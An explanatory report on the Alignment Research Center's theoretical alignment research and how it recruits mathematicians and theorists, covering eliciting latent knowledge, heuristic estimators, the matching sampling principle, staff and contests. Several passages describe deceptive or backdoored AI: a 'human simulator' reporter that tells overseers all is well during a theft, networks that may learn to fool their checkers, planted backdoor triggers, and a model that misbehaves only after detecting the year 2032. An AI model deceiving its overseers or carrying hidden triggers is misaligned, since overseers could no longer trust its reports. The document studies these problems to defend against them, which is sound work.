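# The Alignment Research Center's hiring of mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists

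## What does the Alignment Research Center work on, and why does it want theorists?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small non-profit in Berkeley, California. It does theoretical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Paul Christiano, who has a doctorate in statistical learning theory and had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, announced ARC as a new organisation in April 2021 (*Announcing the alignment research center*). He later took a technical post at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and announced his return as ARC's executive director in *Returning to ARC* (2026).

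ARC once also housed a team called ARC Evals, which tested AI models. That team announced in September 2023 that it would leave, and in December it became a separate non-profit called METR. The theory team kept the name ARC. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a mathematically minded visitor recalled ARC's reputation among safety groups as "unusually theoretical and abstract". Because of the kind of problem it has chosen, ARC looks for people with a strong background in mathematics, physics or computer science, and does not require experience in alignment.

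### Eliciting latent knowledge

ARC's first large problem was eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or how to train an AI system to report honestly what it believes, including things its overseers cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with an imaginary vault, where an AI system operates the machinery to protect a diamond. The system is built around a predictor, a learned model that predicts future camera footage from the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People rate samples of predicted footage, and the system then searches for actions whose predicted footage they would rate well.

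Some of those action sequences will be too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might end with the diamond gone and the camera still showing a convincing image of it. The predictor could only have predicted that footage correctly by computing internally that the camera would stop showing the room. The network therefore contains the information the people watching need, but they have no access to it.

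The obvious remedy is to train a second output, a "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can supply correct answers in easy cases and hope that the reporter will also answer honestly in hard ones. Christiano and colleagues objected that two different reporters would do equally well on the easy cases. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal state into human terms and reports the theft, while a "human simulator" computes what a person would conclude from the footage and reports that all is well. There is no clear reason for training to produce the translator. If the people who label the data ever make a mistake, training favours the simulator, because the simulator reproduces the mistake.

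This conclusion comes from a game played on paper rather than an experiment. A "builder" proposes a way of training, and a "breaker" describes a possible network on which it would fail. One coherent failure is enough to send the builder back, however unlikely that network may be. *ARC is hiring* (2021) explains that ARC wanted methods that would keep working no matter how far developers scaled up machine learning. A method with a known counterexample does not meet that standard. ARC admits that the standard may reject methods that would have worked on realistic networks. The routine will be familiar to anyone who has looked for a counterexample to a conjecture or an attack on a cipher.

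### Why the existing tools were not enough

By late 2024 ARC had dropped most of the approaches in the ELK report. The line of research it kept, which ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* set out in November 2022, asks why the network predicts a picture of a diamond, rather than asking the network whether the diamond is there. Normally the picture stays the same from frame to frame because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a good fake between two frames, the picture stays the same for a different reason. The idea is to find the normal explanation using cases known to involve no tampering, then check whether it still accounts for the prediction in each new case.

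That plan needs a definition of "explanation" that a computer can apply, and ARC did not think the available tools supplied one.

Formal proof is the strictest candidate, and it is far too demanding. ARC did not expect anyone to prove even that a diamond present now will probably be present a moment later, if the predictor works by something like a detailed simulation of physics. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) doubted that people are justified in expecting proofs of even very simple properties of very small models.

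Developers now judge networks mostly by sampling, which means running the network on many inputs and counting what happens. Sampling works poorly for failures too rare to turn up in the sample and for kinds of input nobody has tried. It also cannot distinguish a good answer given for a good reason from one given for a bad reason, which is the difficulty with the vault.

Interpretability researchers look for reasons for a network's behavior by trying to reverse-engineer it into something people can follow. But ARC pointed out in 2023 that several of the field's central concepts, including "feature", have only informal definitions. A large network may also work in a way that people could not follow at all.

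ARC wanted arguments that a machine could check, like proofs, but that stayed uncertain and open to correction, like an interpretability researcher's account. The arguments did not need to make sense to a human reader.

### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians already argue this way informally, for example when they estimate how common twin primes are (pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13). Among the numbers up to a large N, about one in ln N is prime. It is very hard to calculate how often x and x + 2 are both prime, but mathematicians who know of no connection between the two events can multiply their probabilities and guess 1/(ln N)². That gives about N/(ln N)² twin pairs below N.

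Christiano and colleagues call this step the presumption of independence, and they credit the mathematician Terence Tao with an earlier statement of it. When nothing is known about how X and Y are related, the method is to guess that the average of their product is the product of their averages, or E[XY] = E[X]·E[Y]. The guess stands until someone points out a relation. For twin primes, if x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the twin-prime estimate by about 30%. The same method applied to x and x + 1 predicts infinitely many prime pairs until it is corrected for the fact that one of the two numbers is always even.

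A heuristic estimator would turn this habit into an algorithm. It takes a formal description of a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a number as its best guess. Unlike a proof checker, which reaches no verdict when given a faulty proof, it returns a guess even with no arguments at all. It accepts many arguments at once because each new argument may overturn an earlier one.

The paper illustrates this with Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and similar gates. The task is to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 on random inputs. Suppose one argument proves that the output is 1 exactly when ten internal values are all 1, and that each value is 1 half the time. If there is no apparent link between the values, the estimate should be 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If a second argument then proves that two of the values almost always agree, there are effectively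 only nine conditions, and the estimate should double to 2⁻⁹.

Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have, two of them only informally, and knew of no estimator that had all six. For example, the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, proofs should count as arguments, and irrelevant or repeated arguments should not change the estimate.

The researchers gave up on one attractive property, that each valid argument brings the estimate closer to the truth. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and nothing else is known about them, so the estimate of their sum is 0. If someone proves that A is +1, the estimate rises to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and a valid argument has doubled the error from 1 to 2. Someone who wants to mislead can usually do so by choosing which valid arguments to present.

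### Cumulant propagation

The paper's most developed attempt at an estimator works through a calculation step by step, keeping an approximate description of how the values are distributed.

The crudest version of the description consists only of averages. When the calculation adds or multiplies two values, the method adds or multiplies their averages. This fails even on simple calculations. Suppose z follows the standard bell curve, with average 0 and variance 1. The method treats the two factors in z × z as unrelated, so it puts the average of z² at 0 × 0 = 0, when the right answer is 1.

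A better version also tracks covariances, which measure how much two values vary together. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, so this version gives the right answer for z². But three or more values can be related in ways that don't show up in any pair, and cumulants capture these relations too. The first cumulant is the average and the second is the covariance. Each later one measures the relation among a group of values that is left after accounting for the smaller groups within it. Cumulant propagation tracks some cumulants and sets the rest to zero, which is a more general form of the presumption of independence. In this scheme, an "argument" is a list of the cumulants worth tracking.

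*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview from ARC, describes how the procedure works for a neural network. The procedure computes the cumulants of the first layer from the known distribution of the inputs, uses those to compute the cumulants of the second, and continues layer by layer to the output, without running the network on any examples. Tracking more cumulants usually improves the estimate but takes more computing time.

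The method can also give impossible results, such as a negative average for a square. Suppose X, Y and Z each have average 0 and variance 1, and the covariance of Y with each of the other two is 0.9. If the covariance of X with Z is not tracked and is set to zero, the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² comes out at 6 − 7.2 = −1.2. Zero was a poor guess because two quantities that both follow Y closely must also follow each other. A sensible value would have been 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Christiano and colleagues could repair the method for covariances with an acceptable slowdown, but for higher cumulants they knew of no repair that avoided an exponential one.

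### A catastrophe with three conditions

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) has a small worked example of what a good estimator would be worth. Suppose a detector labels a model's output catastrophic only when three conditions hold together. Each condition holds on one input in a million, and the structure of the model shows that the three are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then

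10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Estimating that by sampling would require roughly 10¹⁸ runs, because a smaller number would most likely contain no catastrophe. Someone who knows the structure can measure each condition separately with about a million runs, 3 million in total, and multiply the results.

The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate, and measuring each condition separately would never reveal the error. ARC therefore insists that claims about structure come from the network's weights and not from its observed behaviour. It calls such estimates "mechanistic", a term it has not formally defined but illustrates with an example. Suppose a rough argument puts a network's average output at 0, and the network then returns 1 on each of a hundred of the 2ⁿ possible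 inputs. Sampling gives an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the cases it has checked and does not extrapolate from them to the others. This seems unreasonable for an ordinary program, but less so for a network whose training has rewarded it for appearing well behaved, and perhaps for fooling the people who check it.

ARC calls the three-condition case simplistic. It expects the explanation of a real network to be perhaps as long as the network itself and just as unreadable. Its current conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is only that a mechanistic estimator with a suitable explanation can do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. Finding the explanations is riskier. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano puts the chance of that working at less than 50%, and the chance of ARC reaching its most ambitious goals in time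 at about 10%.

### Problems a newcomer can start on

Many of the remaining questions can be stated without mentioning AI, and a person could make progress on those below without having read anything about alignment. One, from probability, is how to fill in missing cumulants so that no square gets a negative average. A complexity theorist would recognise another, which is how often a given circuit outputs 1 and how good an estimate one can get in limited time. Christiano and colleagues also offer a test case from discrete mathematics, the permanent of a matrix, which is a sum with one term for every way of choosing one entry from each row and column. For a certain class of matrices the full sum cannot be negative, though a partial sum can be, and they knew of no fast and reasonable way to estimate the full sum from some of its terms.

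ARC wanted theorists because its work had run into "concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science", as it wrote in June 2023. It was keen to hire people with that background whether or not they had worked on alignment. The problems ranged from self-contained puzzles about completing matrices to much vaguer questions, with fixing cumulant propagation somewhere in between. Researchers mostly worked alone on a manageable piece and saw an adviser about twice a week, much as they might in a university department. By 2026, ARC was also suggesting in its overview that academics outside the organisation take on pieces of the work. One might extend the results on simple networks to transformers (the design behind today's language models), while another takes Turing machines and a third takes something from condensed matter physics.

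The offer applies better to the estimators than to the rest of the agenda. ARC says in the same overview that it has "a lot of half-baked thoughts" about how to spot structure as training creates it, but no non-trivial example that anyone there fully understands. The work on real-world data still requires too much background to hand to others. ARC has given little attention lately to what exactly a model should be aligned to, partly because the work requires understanding both ARC's methods and the wider field of alignment, and few people do.

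## Whom has the center looked for, how does it choose, and whom has it hired?

ARC published its first call for researchers, *ARC is hiring*, in December 2021. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, then its only research staff, hoped to add one or two people early in 2022. Above all, they wanted people who were excited about proposing algorithms and counterexamples like those in the ELK report. A good candidate might already have some ideas, "even if they don't work". The call did not single out theorists, but it would help to have designed algorithms, proved theorems or formalised concepts, or to have thought a lot about alignment. Broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science would also help, because ARC often drew its test cases from those fields. None of this was required, and they would consider people with no research background.

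By June 2023 ARC had spent about a year on heuristic estimators and had a clearer idea of what it lacked. It wrote that, compared with the last hiring round, it had "more of a need for people with a strong theoretical background", for instance in mathematics, physics or computer science. ARC no longer gave a list of advantages, which had previously included having thought about alignment. It referred applicants to its research problems and suggested that they see whether they could contribute.

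One reader of the call asked why it included physics. Someone at ARC who was not a physicist replied that theoretical physicists seem to do the same kind of mathematical problem-solving. A few of ARC's topics, such as permanents, also appear in quantum field theory, but that was a weak reason to prefer physicists. Probability, computational complexity and discrete mathematics came up most often, and a new researcher could learn what was needed along the way.

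Another reader could not see why people should drop their other work for the open problems in ARC's 2022 paper on the presumption of independence, which had not made clear what anyone would do with the solutions. ARC accepted that this was a reasonable view and that its writing on the applications was neither clear nor complete. Now that it was hiring again, it needed to explain why estimators would be valuable. This difficulty comes with recruiting outside the field, since a mathematician who has never worried about AI has plenty of other open problems to work on and needs a reason to choose ARC's.

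The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paused hiring in January 2024 and expected to reopen in the second half of that year. It now offers visiting posts year-round. Most of its successful candidates have a strong theoretical background, and machine learning experience helps but is not required. ARC is also "tentatively accepting expressions of interest" from engineers who would use AI to automate its research, though it has no definite plan to hire any. In August 2026, Christiano advertised for someone to lead that automation.

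### How ARC chooses

Applicants in 2021 filled in a short form, had a two-hour remote interview and spent a day at the office. One abstract of *ARC is hiring* describes that day as a paid work sample. ARC preferred to add a longer trial, but recognised that not everyone could do one.

In 2023 the hiring process began with a three-hour take-home test of mathematics and computer science puzzles, followed by a half-hour phone call on non-technical matters and then a day on site. ARC offered to pay candidates for their time where it could, and aimed to decide within six weeks. It had no fixed number of posts and planned to hire more people if the applications were stronger. Most full-time salaries in both rounds were between $150,000 and $400,000 a year, depending on experience. Interns in the first round earned $15,000 a month.

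A reader asked ARC how hard its take-home test was, and whether the center wanted "math Olympiad level theorists" or just people who could handle graduate-level work. ARC answered that the questions varied but were generally easier than olympiad problems, and that graduates with a relevant background should be able to do them. It said it ultimately cared about research ability, not the ability to solve self-contained problems in a limited time, so it also looked at other evidence, such as an applicant's research record. It acknowledged that research ability is "unfortunately very hard" to assess.

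That answer doesn't quite fit the test, which consists of timed, self-contained problems. But the test makes sense as a first filter, because the real assessment comes later, in visiting posts that let both sides find out whether the person can do the research. In 2023 a visit lasted one to three months, and ARC expected to invite about half of its visitors to join full-time. It thought it could offer permanent posts straight away only to people with a "legible research track-record". The arrangement has hardly changed since. Visits now typically last ten weeks, most of the team first came as visitors, and ARC sets "significantly higher requirements" for anyone who wants to skip that stage.

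A trial of this kind probably measures the right thing better than any puzzle can. It also requires a bigger commitment from the candidate, and a doctoral student with a free summer can arrange ten weeks in Berkeley more easily than someone with a teaching job and a family.

Some people arrive less formally. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* is a first-person account by a visitor with a background in statistical physics, who met the ARC researcher Mike Winer at a workshop on AI and physics in New York. Winer later came to Yale to give a talk, the two had dinner, and an invitation followed. During the two-week visit in late 2025, ARC gave the visitor small research projects suited to a statistical physicist. The visitor found the problems "astonishingly concrete" and described the daily work as arguing with colleagues at a whiteboard about combinatorics.

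### A prize and a training programme

Early in 2022 ARC also tried a public contest. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a way of training an AI system that survived every counterexample ARC had described so far. A proposal could win without solving the problem, even if ARC then found a new counterexample to it. The top prize was for a promising idea that ARC had not considered, or one that it could break only with a new idea of its own.

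ARC wrote that a major purpose of the contest was to support people in "understanding the problem well enough to start contributing", and that it would reward good ideas even if it had already had them. It encouraged questions, "no matter how 'dumb' they are", and offered to tell people who sent a rough outline whether the idea might qualify. Entrants were in effect playing the builder's side of the game that Christiano and Xu played at work, so the contest was a fair sample of the job.

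The contest drew 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. The awards totalled $274,000, less than a year's pay for one researcher at the top of ARC's salary range.

How well the contest worked for finding staff is less clear. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC judged 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round. Jacob Hilton won $10,000 for his own proposal and shared $5,000 with Holly Mandel for another. By June 2023 he was one of ARC's three permanent researchers. None of the other named winners from that round is on ARC's staff lists of June 2023 or September 2026. Hilton had worked at OpenAI, where Christiano had led alignment research, so ARC may not have needed a contest to find him.

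MATS, a programme that places newcomers with established alignment researchers, is now a more regular route into ARC. In the earlier version of *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, MATS required applicants to ARC's stream to know the mathematics of a strong undergraduate major at a top-20 university. They also had to be able to do productive research without a formal statement of the problem, since ARC's researchers spend much of their time looking for the right statement. In the latest version, MATS also accepts an equivalent background in physics or computer science, and it prefers but no longer requires the ability to work without a formal problem. It now requires good technical communication and an interest in ARC's wider agenda.

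Both versions are aimed at people who might want to join ARC full-time by September 2027, so the stream is clearly meant for recruiting as well as teaching. Trainees see their mentor for at least an hour a week and spend about a quarter of their time working with others or learning about their research. Most projects are theoretical. A trainee might design an algorithm that estimates a small network's average output, or look for a case that defeats somebody else's algorithm, a task that entrants to the 2022 contest would have found familiar.

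### Who came

In June 2023, the permanent theory team was Christiano, Xu and Hilton, with up to three temporary members at any time. Christiano has a doctorate from the theory group in Berkeley's computer science department, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*. Hilton has a doctorate in set theory from the University of Leeds and had worked at OpenAI on interpretability and on training models from human feedback, according to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*.

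ARC brought in theorists before it advertised for them. Neyman dates his first internship there to 2022, and Lecomte visited that summer. Both were doctoral students in theoretical computer science and later joined the staff.

Eric Neyman wrote his thesis at Columbia on reasoning about uncertainty when information, communication and computation are limited. That topic is a close match for a project on heuristic estimators, and he became a co-author of the 2022 paper that introduced them. Victor Lecomte, who finished his doctorate at Stanford in 2025, worked on computational complexity, particularly proving that certain problems need large circuits. He writes that since 2023 he has been turning towards "slightly more useful things", including learning theory and algorithms.

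George Robinson's background was much further from ARC's work. As a doctoral student at Oxford, he studied number theory under Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Robinson's interests included the Langlands program, a set of conjectures linking number theory to other parts of mathematics, which has no obvious use in explaining a neural network. Winer is a statistical physicist who studies how large numbers of objects that follow simple rules can produce complicated behaviour, such as magnetism. In late 2025 he was a postdoctoral researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and was affiliated with ARC.

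Wilson Wu had already worked on explaining neural networks. According to MATS, his earlier research covered compact proofs, which are short formal guarantees about how well a model performs, and singular learning theory, which applies algebraic geometry to the statistics of learning.

The Alignment Research Center has also worked with visitors and collaborators outside its staff, including Gabriel Wu and David Matolcsi. The center describes Matolcsi as a former researcher there, and he now works for the European AI Office, the European Commission's body for overseeing AI. Zihao Chen, Jacob Stavrianos, Jiawei Li and Michael Sklar have also contributed to the center's work in various roles.

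### Departures and a return

In the largest change, Christiano left to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, his job there was to design and run tests of advanced models for abilities that matter to national security. Hilton took over as executive director and still held the post in May 2026. In June, MATS's *Paul Christiano* still described Christiano as a technical adviser to the government who had "previously" run ARC.

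Christiano announced his return as executive director that summer, in a post that GreaterWrong, a mirror of several alignment forums, dates to 4 August. Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. Christiano wrote in August that ARC's research would be his main focus for the next six months, though he kept a government advisory role for one day a week. In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security at OpenAI.

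In September 2026 the Alignment Research Center listed five full-time researchers: Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Winer. All five now mentor for MATS. Xu, Neyman and Robinson were not on the list, though Neyman's own undated site describes him as a researcher at ARC. Robinson has become an independent researcher and, according to MATS's *George Robinson*, wants to lead a group in London that supports ARC's agenda. He offers his own MATS stream there.

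### How many are olympiad mathematicians?

According to official records, two of the five won medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano won silver for the United States in 2008, ranking 116th with 23 points out of 42. When the Mathematical Association of America (MAA, 2008) announced the team, he was a school student in San Jose who spent most of his time on piano, programming, mathematics and computer science.

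ARC's Victor Lecomte is almost certainly the Lecomte who won silver for Belgium at the 2013 IMO, placing 110th with 26 points. ARC's Lecomte took his first degree at UCLouvain in Belgium, and Piraux (2016), in *UCL team wins the 2016 Benelux Algorithm Programming Contest*, reported that a Victor Lecomte was on the winning team with Simon Tihon, who had been on the 2013 olympiad team.

Winer won a silver medal at the International Physics Olympiad as a second-year high school student, according to the University of Maryland's *Growing into a Physicist at UMD*. In his last year of high school, he won $150,000 and a top medal from the Intel Science Talent Search. That contest judges original research, which is closer than olympiad problems to what ARC says it is looking for.

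The IMO lists the name Dávid Matolcsi with a bronze medal for Hungary in 2018 and a silver in 2019. This may well be ARC's former researcher, but a matching name doesn't prove it. Hilton, Neyman, Robinson and Wilson Wu describe their research in their short public biographies and mention no contests.

The description "olympiad mathematicians" has some basis, but it gives the wrong idea of how ARC hires, and "research theorists" would be more accurate. Because Christiano founded ARC, Lecomte is the only person it has hired whose mathematical olympiad medal is reasonably certain. When Lecomte first visited, he had won the medal nine years earlier and was doing a doctorate in complexity theory. At least four of the five researchers on the September 2026 list have doctorates, in subjects from set theory to statistical physics.

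## What have the people it hired produced?

Neyman wrote the 2022 paper on the presumption of independence with ARC's two original researchers, Christiano and Xu. Since then the people ARC hired have done most of the writing. In 2025, while Christiano was working for the government, six of them published the principle that now guides ARC's research.

### Two papers from 2024

Two hires, Hilton and Lecomte, wrote *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* with Christiano and Xu. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model misbehave on a secret input, the trigger. The paper describes a game in which an attacker plants a backdoor for a randomly chosen trigger and leaves the model's behaviour on almost all other inputs unchanged. A defender then receives an input and has to decide whether it is the trigger.

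The four researchers proved that if an algorithm can efficiently learn a class of functions, a defender can efficiently protect it against an attacker's hidden changes. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, there is no efficient defence for circuits in general, because the attacker can scramble the circuit to hide the change. This suggests that there may be no efficient way to work out every network's goals from its weights.

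Former intern Gabriel Wu and Hilton wrote the other paper. They tried to estimate how often a small language model would produce a particular output that was too rare to show up in a sample. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) motivated the problem with the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032.

The tests used transformers of one to four layers. One family of methods searched for inputs that produced the rare output, then corrected the estimate for the bias this introduced. Another fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolated to the tail. Both beat ordinary sampling, and the search methods did better than extrapolation. ARC would have preferred the opposite result, since extrapolation is closer to what it wants to do and a search can miss a well-hidden trigger.

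### The no-coincidence conjecture

Neyman published ARC's next conjecture in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). The idea is that if a circuit has a property that would be extremely unlikely by chance, there is a reason for it that can be given to a computer in a short text.

The formal version concerns reversible circuits, which turn 3n bits into 3n bits without losing information. The unlikely property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. In a random circuit, each has about one chance in a thousand of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand of them should do so. The chance that none do is roughly e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

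Neyman conjectured that there is a checking algorithm that takes a circuit and a certificate, runs in time polynomial in the circuit's size, and meets two conditions:

- Every circuit with the property has a certificate of polynomial length that the checker accepts.
- For 99% of random circuits, the checker accepts no certificate at all.

The certificate can be an argument that falls short of proof, which ARC has wanted since 2022, because the checker may wrongly accept some circuits that lack the property, as long as they are rare among random circuits. If the checker never made that mistake, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

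A version of the no-coincidence conjecture for neural networks needs a suitable definition of a "random" network, one whose outputs on different inputs are almost unrelated. Otherwise a surprising pattern might be an ordinary feature of random networks. *Wide neural networks as a baseline for the computational no-coincidence conjecture* (2025), by John Dunbar and the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, shows when very wide random networks meet this requirement. With a natural choice of settings, their outputs are nearly independent exactly when the activation function, the fixed function a network applies between matrix multiplications, is nonlinear and averages zero over the standard bell curve.

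The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, fails this test because its average is about 0.4. Subtracting that average makes it pass. Tanh passes unchanged because its positive and negative values cancel.

### The matching sampling principle

The no-coincidence conjecture concerns a yes-or-no question about one strange property. An overseer would want a number, such as the probability that a model does something catastrophic. During 2025, ARC reorganised its research around estimating such numbers at least as well as sampling does. ARC hires Neyman, Lecomte, Wilson Wu, Winer, Hilton and Robinson set out this aim, called the matching sampling principle, in *Competing with sampling*.

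The principle gives the estimator a network, an explanation of the network's structure and an error tolerance ε. The explanation can be at most proportional in length to the network's list of weights. ARC then asks for three things:

- The estimator takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what sampling would achieve with 1/ε² runs.
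- It is mechanistic.

With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator can take about as long as 10,000 runs and must be as accurate as 10,000 random samples.

As first stated, the principle had a loophole. The explanation could contain the network's average output, and the estimator could copy it. ARC closed the loophole by giving the network a second input, called the context. The estimator now has to find the average output for a randomly chosen context, and its error is averaged over contexts. A 100-bit context has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, so the explanation can't list the average for each one and has to describe something about how the network works.

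ARC reasons that an estimator that never extrapolates should keep up with sampling, because an error large enough for sampling to detect must have a cause. Suppose a rough argument puts a circuit's average output at 0.5 and the truth is 0.49, a gap that about 10,000 samples would reveal. Several gates might reuse the same inputs, in which case the explanation can point that out. Or only ten of the circuit's input bits might matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only has to identify the ten bits, and the estimator can check the combinations itself.

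If it has time for only 512 of them, it can treat the rest as 50/50 and will do only slightly better than sampling. ARC therefore promises only to match sampling in general, but it expects to do much better on trained networks, which have far more structure to exploit.

The principle is still a bold guess. It implies that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and the two networks' strategies.

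It is also not fully formal, because "mechanistic" still has no definition, though ARC's researchers say they agree well enough on particular cases for the idea to guide them. Defining it as a ban on random numbers would still allow methods that run the network on a fixed, evenly spread set of inputs and assume it behaves the same way on the others.

ARC's first successes were on problems that involved no training. One problem was to estimate how often a random direction lies on the correct side of all of many random planes at once. The researchers took the planes one at a time and kept a simple polynomial approximation of the answer so far. ARC later extended the method to a wider family of problems involving averages of random products. These include random logical formulas and the permanent of a matrix whose entries are randomly +1 or −1.

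### Random networks

The strongest result so far comes from a May 2026 paper on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks that alternate matrix multiplication with an activation function. Four hires, Wilson Wu, Lecomte, Winer and Robinson, are joint first authors. The joint senior authors are Hilton, who also joined ARC, and Christiano, who founded it.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the average output of a network with known random weights over normally distributed inputs, without running the network. It uses cumulant propagation, the layer-by-layer method from ARC's 2022 paper, and can also track higher cumulants to reduce the error.

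The 2022 recipe does not work well enough by itself. Different neurons in a wide random network are only weakly related, so the method can drop most of the detail about pairs and larger groups. But a neuron is strongly related to itself, so the same shortcut there leaves an error that does not shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore handle repeated neurons separately and keep one extra summary number when the highest cumulant order is odd. When they removed these two corrections, the error stopped falling with width, as their theory predicted. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* credits the discovery of such details to the new goal of beating sampling.

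The theorem compares computing times for the same accuracy. For a network n neurons wide with a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², because each run takes about n² operations. The best version of ARC's method takes time proportional to n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n. It achieves this by storing the largest table of cumulants in compressed form. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and requires ε² to shrink at least as fast as 1/n². The theorem does not specify how wide a network has to be before the advantage appears.

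For that, Wu and colleagues ran experiments on ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide, and used about 17 billion samples per network to establish the right answers. At the full width of 256, the results depended heavily on depth:

| Hidden layers | Best versions of ARC's method compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better, and in some cases more |
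| 8 | Worse than sampling once the method tracks fourth-order cumulants |

At four layers, the method sometimes matched the error of ordinary sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which replaces random inputs with more evenly spread ones, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only one to ten.

The results on rare events matter more for safety. The researchers changed the last layer to output whether a value exceeded 3, then estimated how often it did. They compared their method with 5,695 random samples, which took about the same amount of computation. When the true probability is below one in 5,695, sampling does worse than guessing zero. ARC's method had a typical error under 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that, or about one in 570,000, and it outperformed every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

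They also trained a small network to imitate another by reducing the estimated error instead of the error on examples. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

The main limitation is that the method relies on the weights being random, which is not the case in deployed networks. Wu and colleagues also conjecture that the error grows with the ratio of layers to width raised to the power of the highest cumulant order they track. They do not know how to match sampling in very deep networks, or in narrow ones when the required error is very small.

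The savings are also measured in operations rather than running time. The method often runs slower than sampling, because minor steps that add little to the operation count take up most of the time. ARC did not seriously try to optimise the code for real hardware, so this looks like the easiest of the three limitations to fix.

### Trained networks, and a conjecture that failed

The Alignment Research Center compares the random-network result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so the next step is to update the estimate after each small change during training. In a trained network, a few complicated relations among neurons can become important, and the estimator needs information about which ones to track. ARC hopes to record this information as the relations emerge, and then train the model to lower the estimated chance of catastrophe.

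Even very small trained networks have been hard to explain. In *AlgZoo*, Hilton (2026) released models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next largest that its researchers studied seriously has 432, and they could not fully explain it. The random networks with four hidden layers in the May paper have 327,680 weights, so size is not the main difficulty.

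Another line of work ended in December 2026. With N samples, the squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N, so the squared errors for N = 1, 2, 3, … add up to infinity. ARC had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator could always do slightly better, with squared errors that fall a little faster than 1/N and have a finite sum. The conjecture would have given ARC a purely formal target, which AI systems could work on without judging what counts as mechanistic.

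An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample just as ARC was about to publish its work on the conjecture. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that they checked the counterexample in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. It does not refute the weaker matching sampling principle, and several estimators still achieve the speedup on particular problems, such as random logical formulas.

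The nine authors include Christiano, several current and former staff, and visitors. The work had taken about a person-year. Hilton and colleagues call spending that time a strategic mistake, even given what they knew beforehand, because they should have expected AI systems to have a good chance of solving such a well-defined problem soon. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure.

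### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC also invited outsiders to improve on its random-network method by launching a contest with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine learning competitions (Alignment Research Center, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, 2026). Christiano, Hilton and Wilson Wu organised it for ARC.

Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average value of each neuron. AIcrowd ranks programs by their squared error on the last layer, with a bonus for using less computation than allowed. Entrants may use any method, including sampling. They may also use language models as much as they like, partly because ARC wanted to see how far AI systems could get on a problem with a clear score.

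AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced the main competition, which opened on 18 June with $50,000 in prizes. The networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, four times deeper than in the warm-up round. That depth was difficult for ARC's own method, which had already struggled at eight layers. The compute budget allowed for roughly 65,000 ordinary runs of the network.

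Sampling performed best, but in much more refined forms than the random draws in ARC's paper. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used a fixed set of inputs from coding theory that covers the possible directions very evenly. The entry scored 4.2 times better than the organisers' sampling reference, including the bonus for unused computation. Several other teams built versions of the same design.

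*Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) lists the AI model Claude Opus 5 as a co-author. Instead of using samples, the entry trained a network to pass cumulant-like summaries from layer to layer. Its score was about three times worse than the sampling reference.

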